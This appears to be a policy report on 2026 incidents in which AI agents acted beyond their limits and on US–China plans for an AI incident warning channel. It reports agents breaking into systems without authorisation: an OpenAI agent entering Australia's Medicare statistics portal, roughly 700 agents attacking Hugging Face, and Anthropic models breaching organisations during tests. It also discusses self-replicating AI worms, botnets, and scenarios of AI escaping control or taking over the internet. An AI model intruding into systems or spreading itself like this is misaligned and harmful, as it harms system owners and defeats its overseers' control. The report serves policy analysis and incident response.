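The computing power an AI needs and the variety of equipment on the internet are strong reasons to doubt a takeover of the "entire internet", but weaker reasons to doubt a smaller disaster. A botnet needs little computing power on most of its devices, because a few copies of an AI could command thousands of hijacked cameras that run no AI. And although equipment varies, many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios*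 (2026) describes how one faulty update from a security company in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Moshe Vardi of Rice University, who also spoke to CBS News, thought an attack could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet.

Other critics question whether the summer's incidents are a guide to the future. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told ETV Bharat that the Hugging Face attack showed negligence rather than a super-capable AI. That is a fair explanation of how the agents got out, but it is less reassuring about future escapes, because some companies will probably be negligent with better models too.

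Anthropic's October experiments were partly an answer to the objection about computing power, but they did not persuade everyone. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", and he saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Michael Bailey, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, objected in Bonifacic (2026), *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that Anthropic had used a simulated network and a trivial method of entry. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver accepted that the conditions were artificial but was still worried by a worm that could improvise.

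*Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (Geo News, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University as saying the likelihood was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". That seems about right for some kind of replicating AI. A takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 looks much less likely, because small models would have to improve on schedule, real defences would have to fail almost everywhere, and defenders would have to respond slowly.

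### What would change minds

Anthropic's forecast for small models has the earliest date, the end of 2026. If small models still can't complete the simplified sequence several months after that, people who expect replicators soon should revise their forecasts to later dates. If the models can, Martin and Bailey could reasonably ask to see them do it on real devices with ordinary security settings and no list of targets.

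A test of persistence would be even more informative. Researchers could release a replicating AI inside a large sealed network and have a professional security team try to remove every copy. Copies surviving for weeks would seriously weaken the sceptics' case, but if the team removed them all within a day or two, Amodei's side ought to accept the result as good news.

Even a careful test would not fully settle whether an AI system can replicate and survive on its own. Uuk and colleagues note that fully realistic evidence of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to obtain responsibly, because nobody should release a self-replicating AI on the real internet. A confirmed case outside the lab would settle the question, but governments would already need the warning arrangements by then. If September 2027 passes without incident, Amodei's forecast will look worse, although companies may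 have tightened their security partly because of warnings like his.

Governments therefore have to decide with incomplete evidence, and diplomacy is slow compared with the technology. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, whereas the success rate of Claude models in Palisade's test rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. That is a good reason to agree now on whom to call about a replicating AI, but not to plan mainly for the loss of the entire internet. An outbreak on a few thousand servers in four countries would be more likely, and it would still be hard for any one government to handle.

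## How warnings reached governments in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of companies and governments in several countries, though no government has yet had to chase a replicating AI across borders. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent got into a website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, in June. The Australian government found out in September.

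### Eighty-four days in Australia

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards for public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of another, Services Australia. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, it saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. The portal holds no individual patient or financial data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

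Nobody in Australia noticed the intruder, and OpenAI found the breach only while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in. Its security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". In early September Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government received no formal notice until a week later, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

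OpenAI emailed the notice at 2.42 am on 10 September to a mailbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia checked the mailbox once a day and began dealing with the email almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. Its staff started testing for the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. At 5.26 pm that day they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and at 6 pm they took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear until 19 September.

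The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 93 days after it happened. OpenAI recorded the breach after about 55 days and wrote to Australia 29 days later. The news then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office from within the Australian government.

OpenAI's wording probably contributed to the last nine. Its security team described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found, and said it had no evidence that the model had seen personal information. Services Australia treated the email much like any tip about a faulty website and rated the impact "low". That was reasonable for the flaw itself. But the email also meant that a foreign company's AI had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to, and other agencies needed to know that. On 19 September a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. Garrett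 McDonald, the agency's security chief, replied that it had not, because his team had first wanted to verify and fix the problem.

Some officials also wanted to control the publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six incidents in other countries, and on 18 September a minister's staff worried that the company would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. McDonald planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The portal had already been offline for three days, so there was less reason for the secrecy that victims often need while they repair a system. If the same agent had been inside another country's health service, a promise to Australia not to publish could have delayed the warning to that country.

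### What the delay cost

The portal stayed online for 89 days after the break-in, with a flaw that anyone else could have found. OpenAI knew about the flaw for the last 34 of those days. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers now take about 10 hours to exploit a newly detected flaw, down from about two and a half years.

The damage seems to have been small. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor for personal privacy, but also serious. The delay did more harm to the company's relations with the government, which set up a taskforce and began considering criminal penalties. Yet the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so notifying one part of a government evidently does not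 count as notifying the rest.

A similar delay with a replicating AI would be far more dangerous, since the Palisade agent needed only hours to spread abroad.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the people affected, and had learned that it was better to share partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. The Australian government had no independent way of finding out, so it depended on a foreign company to search its own records and disclose the breach.

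By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving misaligned agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the company had found its agents inside at least five Australian federal and state websites and was checking its testing back to November 2025. OpenAI gave warning of a later breach more quickly, telling the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026).

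No law had required OpenAI to tell anyone. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and both said they would welcome a legal duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. Ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". They published the recommendations without the review's findings, so the public has no official judgement on the nine days that the news stayed within the government.

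### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and published its first account the next day. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released reports that explained the incident more fully. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

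Public reporting doesn't establish whether either company privately warned any government before telling the public. A foreign government relying on the news would have learned of a break-in on 16 July, and of its cause five days later. During those five days, its officials could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang or a hostile state, which is the danger Bruce Schneier had in mind when he imagined a Chinese model as the attacker. They would have had to wait until late August for a detailed account of how many agents took part and how they worked together, which was too late to help anyone facing a similar attack in July.

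But Hugging Face's quick announcement helped expose another breach. The break-in led OpenAI to review its older tests, and that review uncovered the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had missed the intruders or kept quiet about them, Australia might still not know. This is a good argument for publicly reporting a suspicious incident before anyone knows the cause, at least when doing so won't help the attacker.

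### Other breaches during tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so the earliest breach was at least three months old. It disclosed a fourth case in September. At the Sydney hearing, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Even a negative result like this is useful to a government because it narrows the search.

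Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches that occurred during tests. By 25 September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Although OpenAI is an American company, the American government had no obvious advantage here over the Australian one.

In these cases, a private company ran the tests and decided when to disclose what had happened. When the UK AI Security Institute shut down its own test in July, its staff did not have to wait for a company to finish an investigation.

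### A false alarm in November

The American computer failures of November 2026 led to the opposite problem, official speculation about AI with no evidence behind it. Microsoft's email and office services failed on Thursday 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide for nearly five hours. Customers of several large banks had trouble on Monday 16 November, and on Tuesday Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency's classified network had outages.

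Investigators soon had ordinary explanations for the first two incidents. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect it had introduced in July, which caused no trouble until traffic rose on servers that were already short of capacity. Microsoft also ruled out a cyberattack and AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). In the FAA incident, investigators focused on a contractor's new router in Arkansas, which had flooded an old communications system with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. On 14 November the head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

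Two days later the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that "super intelligence" might be contributing. About three hours before the interview, an unnamed contact in the technology industry had suggested to him that programs that write and repair their own code could be overwhelming older systems. Mullin did not name any such program. IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reports that the government's cybersecurity agency had already told him that the incidents were unrelated and showed no sign of an attack.

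Mullin also said he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. He gave no basis for the figure, and Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) points out that it was not a finding about the cause of any outage. A worried viewer could easily have connected the figure with the AI theory.

On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a congressional committee that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. By then, conspiracy theories about the outages had already led people in the United States and Britain to panic-buy generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026).

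The official explanation did not satisfy everyone. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent behind the failures very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency. The probability of such a coincidence depends on how often these failures normally happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, if serious outages strike independently and average one a week, a week with six or more would come about once in 32 years. If they average three a week, it would come about once every 12 weeks. So if hurried maintenance across the economy raised the outage rate, it could produce a cluster like November's without any attacker.

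AI may have contributed to that hurry. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI tools now find flaws in huge numbers of systems at once, which forces organisations to patch them all immediately. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told the news site Nextgov that most of the outages seemed to come from efforts to patch quickly with AI. This explanation is more plausible than Mullin's, although it rests partly on anonymous sources and does not fit what Microsoft found. A government that suspects rushed patching should ask companies to coordinate their updates, rather than look for an intruder as it should if it suspects a rogue agent.

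### Why it is hard to say whether an AI did it

In the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, the decisive evidence about who was responsible came from OpenAI's records. A victim's logs may show that something got in and what it did, but not whose agent it was. Investigators can rule out an AI by finding the actual fault, as Microsoft did, but this takes time and may not give a complete answer. The FAA, for example, had identified the router but had not yet explained why installing it caused the overload.

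Officials could also ask the AI companies whether one of their agents was involved, but they are unlikely to get a quick and complete answer. Kwon's company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old data for misaligned behaviour, using around 7,000 specialised processors. A search for one date and one victim ought to be much faster, provided the government asks the right company and the company has kept its logs. There may be no company to ask if the agent uses an open-weight model running on private hardware.

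A developer's report about its own AI also needs checking, since the developer has reasons to play down what happened. Services Australia sensibly confirmed that the flaw existed, then checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI reported.

A useful warning would therefore separate what the sender has observed from what the sender suspects. OpenAI's email had other faults, but it mostly did this, because it described what a particular model had done on a particular server. Mullin passed on a guess from someone he would not name. If a government sent a guess like that to a rival over an emergency line, such as the new one between the United States and China, the rival might start looking for an attacker who did not exist.

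Officials can say that an incident has happened and that the cause is unknown, as Hugging Face did on 16 July. They shouldn't wait for certainty, which was OpenAI's mistake in August.

### Where the time went

The table gives the delay between each incident and the first known notice to a government or the public. For Hugging Face, the delay runs from the last day of the attack.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First known notice | Delay |
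| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | Email to Services Australia, 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Public notices: the victim's on 16 July, OpenAI's on 21 July | 3 days for the break-in, 8 for its cause |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | Public statement, 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
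| US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | By 25 September | Public statement, by 25 September | Unclear |

Most of the delay in the Medicare case came from late detection. A hotline or reporting law could not have shortened the first 55 days, because nobody had yet detected anything to report. Only closer monitoring of running agents, by the developer or by the owners of the systems they reach, would have done so.

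OpenAI waited another 29 days to send the email because it had no legal duty to tell a foreign government and chose to keep investigating. If it had sent the same email on 12 August and Services Australia had reacted at the same speed, the portal would have been offline by about 17 August, four weeks earlier than it was.

OpenAI also had no agreed contact in Canberra, or didn't use one. The Signals Directorate could have alerted Services Australia and the prime minister's office the same day, so calling it might have saved most of the five days between the email and the shutdown of the portal. In this case, the missing contact caused the shortest of the three delays. But if an AI were still copying itself, those five days could matter more than all the other days lost, because every hour would give it more machines to hide on.

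## Whether the United States and China will warn each other

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a known place to send urgent messages about AI incidents, which OpenAI and Australia had lacked in the Medicare case. By early December neither government had said publicly who would receive such a message or what would justify sending one. Their earlier attempt to talk about AI risk had lapsed within a year.

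### A first attempt that lapsed

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, the two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI, and the two presidents authorised officials to start work the following year.

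Those officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) named two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, as leaders of the American side. China put its Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, supported by the technology and industry ministries. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* takes this to mean that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

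Four people who attended the discussion told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In public, Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive", and Beijing described it in similarly polite terms. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no projects.

Former American officials explain the Chinese response in different ways. Jake Sullivan told the newspaper that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thinks Chinese officials really did find loss of control abstract, because China was concentrating on using AI in its industries. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it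 claimed.

The difference matters for a warning line because a government that finds runaway AI implausible won't train anybody to recognise it, whereas one that feigned indifference as a bargaining tactic could change its position within a week. Both explanations come from the American side, so neither is conclusive.

As of mid-2026, the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China was the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The statement covers one use of AI and doesn't oblige either side to tell the other anything.

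Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department lasted through the change of administration. The channel agreed in 2026 could also end when Trump leaves office, unless permanent staff run it.

### How the talks came back

Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed American and Chinese officials in the spring of 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials from the two countries then quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

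Neither government mentioned AI in its main account of that visit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covered aircraft, beef and rare earths. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) covered trade and Taiwan. The first official word came on 19 May, when Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua reported this in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

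American officials confirmed this only in interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", so he was thinking about misuse by criminals and terrorists, which is a different problem from an AI that nobody is directing. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent also doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI.

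Over the summer, OpenAI's admissions about its agents made runaway AI harder to dismiss as theoretical. By early September, the United States and China had held no official meeting on AI for more than two years, which Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called remarkable. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. The newsletter aisafetychina summarises a Tsinghua scholar's warning that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and wanted narrow measures, including a way to communicate about AI incidents.

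Bessent pressed for such a channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

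### What the two governments have put in writing

Each government publishes its own account of a summit, so an outcome is best established when both accounts include it. The table compares the two governments' accounts of the three summits in 2026 and adds separate statements by American officials.

| Summit | American text | Chinese text | What American officials said separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
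| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI | Nothing on AI in the account of the talks; a spokesman announced a government dialogue on 19 May | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors; perhaps some guardrails |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and an agreement to establish an incident channel | The same two outcomes | The dialogue must not become global governance |
| Shenzhen, November | No account in the immediate aftermath | More cooperation on AI, which should stay under human control | Humans to be involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" |

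Only the September outcomes appear in both governments' texts. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. In that text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. The Chinese foreign ministry also described the channel as not yet set up, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

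The American and Chinese texts differ most clearly in what they call the technology. The White House wrote of "super intelligence" incidents and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese ministry kept using "AI". The difference is harmless as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. If a future official took the term literally, the American text would cover only systems far more capable than today's, which would exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

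Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An incident channel meets that condition because it sets no rules.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" but warned against illusions about the differences between them. Because the speech was prepared, it is good evidence of American intentions, but it doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

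### What officials said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted soon afterwards that Washington had yet to publish its own account. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording is broad enough to cover rogue AI, but it doesn't specify what either country would do about it.

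The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Voice of America reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included this pledge. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese text named no limits on military systems, and asks whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

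If the pledge is real, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the White House announced the Lima commitment in formal language after a long negotiation, while the public knows of the Shenzhen pledge only from one American official's interview. Chinese officials could later give a different version without contradicting anything they have published.

At the White House on 20 November, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. He could have meant the incident channel, the military pledge or something new. A day earlier he had told the APEC summit that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the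 technology, so he may have changed his mind. Chinese officials planning for an emergency can't rely on the guardrails until somebody writes them down.

The September announcement promised another exchange under the new dialogue by November. The Korea Times took this to mean the Shenzhen meeting. If that is right, the dialogue's first session since its creation was part of a summit that also had to deal with chips, tariffs and drugs. Public accounts of the summit don't describe any separate discussion among technical staff.

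### What the channel still lacks

Suppose an American company's agent gets into the computers of a Chinese port on a Saturday night. On the public record, the arrangement leaves four things undecided:

- **What counts as an incident.** Stephen Wu, an investor who sent written comments to the news agency AFP, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. An official in Washington who learned about the port would have to decide alone whether it qualified.
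- **Who answers.** Wu also asked who sits at each end. Bessent has led for the American side, but neither government has named an office that would take a call at the weekend.
- **How fast, and how much.** Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Neither government has announced a deadline, so a warning after a month would break no published rule.
- **What companies must tell their own government.** In this example the company would probably know first, and if it kept investigating for 29 days, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, Washington would have nothing to pass on.

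Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would also need technical staff, perhaps in their existing AI safety bodies. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and doesn't create such a reporting requirement.

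The governments may have settled some of these points privately. Keeping a telephone number secret is sensible, but a secret definition would be harder to justify, because companies can't report the right incidents if they don't know which ones count.

### What should trigger a call

Several specialists have suggested what the channel should be for. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gave the example of agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He said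 it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

These were brief suggestions rather than draft rules, but they would still lead to quite different calls in three cases: a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, an accidental attack that closes a hospital, and an AI copying itself between rented and hijacked servers before it has done any visible damage.

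| Proposed trigger | Portal break-in | Hospital shut down | AI copying itself, no damage yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it enters a machine without permission |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | Yes | Not yet |
| Access to sensitive infrastructure (LaRoche) | Unclear | Yes | Only if it reaches such a system |
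| Threat to national security (US proposal before the summit) | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |

Triolo's trigger is the only one that would clearly produce a warning about the copying AI while there was still time to contain it. Its drawback is that it would also produce many other warnings. By October, OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and if the channel carried every such case, the people receiving the warnings might stop reading them.

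Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly critical infrastructure, should quickly reach both leaders. Her rule for informing leaders could be combined with Triolo's trigger, so that technical staff would exchange short notices about unauthorised access and alert their superiors only if an AI was spreading or had reached a critical system.

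Deliberate attacks are harder to handle through a warning line. A government won't announce its own attack, although it could warn that criminals had stolen a model and were using it. A government could also call to deny responsibility, but an attacker would do the same. The denial is more believable if it comes before the victim complains and includes something the victim can check, such as when the sender shut the agent down.

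### Whether the relationship will bear it

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He does see some value in dialogue to help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

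His doubts apply more to a common set of rules than to a warning line. Chan also considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman made a similar point about an unofficial dialogue that the think tank runs with Tsinghua. He said such exchanges rest on mutual interest rather than trust.

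Still, Washington supports the arrangement because it feels safely ahead, and that is a weakness. Bessent said in May that he didn't think the talks would happen if China were leading. If American officials still think that way when the gap narrows, they may lose interest in the channel just when both countries have the most dangerous systems. Each country would benefit from hearing about an escaped AI no matter which was ahead, so they would do well to set up the channel before the gap closes.

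Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect the sensitive information they share. An American company will be slow to report a flaw in its model if it expects the details to reach a Chinese competitor.

Military talks give some idea of the likely pace of any agreement on AI warnings. After the September summit, China's foreign ministry said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. They still hadn't finished it by early December, and differing views within the American administration had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Officials from both countries did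 keep meeting, in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air.

### Between Shenzhen and Miami

Relations became more strained after Shenzhen. The United States had tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, which Beijing called "economic coercion". The US government then warned American firms that China's business environment had deteriorated, and China's commerce ministry told Washington to stop its "malicious smearing", as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports. But Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States was not pursuing the "strangulation of China".

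Neither government had announced a further step on the incident channel by early December. Their next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Dnews expects Trump and Xi to meet privately there, for the fourth time since May (*Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*). The summit itself is unlikely to take up AI safety, since Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Patrick (2026) reported in July that the American hosts had also stripped down the agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

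The two leaders could make the channel more useful without a breakthrough by naming an office on each side, giving staff a provisional list of triggers and scheduling a test call. If they can't manage even that while they argue about chips, McGuire's estimate of the relationship will look right. Taking these steps during the dispute would be some evidence that they can keep a warning line separate from it.

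### What a first call, or silence, would show

The first call could be a question, such as Chinese officials asking Washington whether an unfamiliar AI agent they had found in a government network belonged to an American company. A prompt and accurate answer would show that somebody was on duty and had access to the companies' records, but it wouldn't show that either government would volunteer bad news.

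If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese system before Beijing had noticed, that would be much stronger evidence of cooperation, because Washington would be admitting a failure it might have hidden. The other government's reaction would matter as much as the warning. If Beijing used the admission to demand looser chip controls, or Washington used a Chinese admission to justify tighter ones, neither government would be likely to report another failure.

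A lack of calls is harder to interpret. Suppose that the two countries together have an average of two incidents a year that deserve a call, and that these occur independently. Even if both governments reported every incident, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no calls in the first six months. The chance of no calls in two years would be less than 2 per cent, so by then silence would strongly suggest that at least one government was withholding warnings. But nobody outside the two governments can say how many calls to expect until the governments define an incident, and the governments might keep a real call secret.

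The public could learn more from an incident that became known in some other way. If an American company disclosed that its AI agents had spent three weeks inside a Chinese ministry's website, reporters could ask Chinese officials when they had first heard from Washington.

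## What nuclear, naval and disease warning arrangements have achieved

Governments have been setting up ways to warn each other about accidents for more than sixty years, and many proposals for AI warnings borrow from these arrangements. Leaders have rarely used their hotlines for real warnings, but naval officers and computer specialists have sent many to their foreign counterparts through less famous channels.

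| Arrangement | What triggers a notice | Who sends it | Deadline | If a state stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moscow–Washington hotline (1963) | An "emergency", which the agreement doesn't define | The head of government | None | Nothing |
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | A planned action that could endanger ships or aircraft, or an incident between the navies | The navies, using naval attachés for incidents | Three to five days before a planned action; none for incidents | The other navy complains, at the latest at the annual review |
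| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | A radioactive release, actual or likely, that could cross a border and affect safety there | The government responsible for the site | "Forthwith" | Talks, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the state has opted out |
| International Health Regulations (revised 2005) | An event that meets two of four tests, or one of a few listed diseases | A national office that is always on duty | 24 hours after assessing the event, which should take at most 48 | The World Health Organization (WHO) can ask questions and tell other countries |
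| US–China military lines (since 1998) | Mostly left to each side's judgement | Defence officials and commanders | Usually none | Nothing |
| National computer emergency teams (since 1988) | An attack that involves another team's network | Technical staff | Usually none | Other teams trust it less |

None of these arrangements imposes a serious penalty for silence, so governments that gave warnings mostly had other reasons.

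### A hotline that leaders used for other things

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders had no fast private connection and relied partly on intermediaries who met in bars and restaurants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Line* (1985). Their agreement of June 1963, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), requires each government to keep the line working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but doesn't require either leader to send one. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward". The line carried text because both sides feared that a mistranslation or an angry tone of voice could make a crisis worse.

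*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) examines the first crisis in which American and Soviet leaders used the hotline. They did not use it for more than three weeks while Israel and its Arab neighbours moved towards war. According to the Office of the Historian's *217. Editorial Note*, the first Soviet message arrived on 5 June 1967, three and a half hours after an aide had telephoned President Johnson to say that fighting had begun. Simon and Simon found that diplomats could have delivered everything in the message a few hours later.

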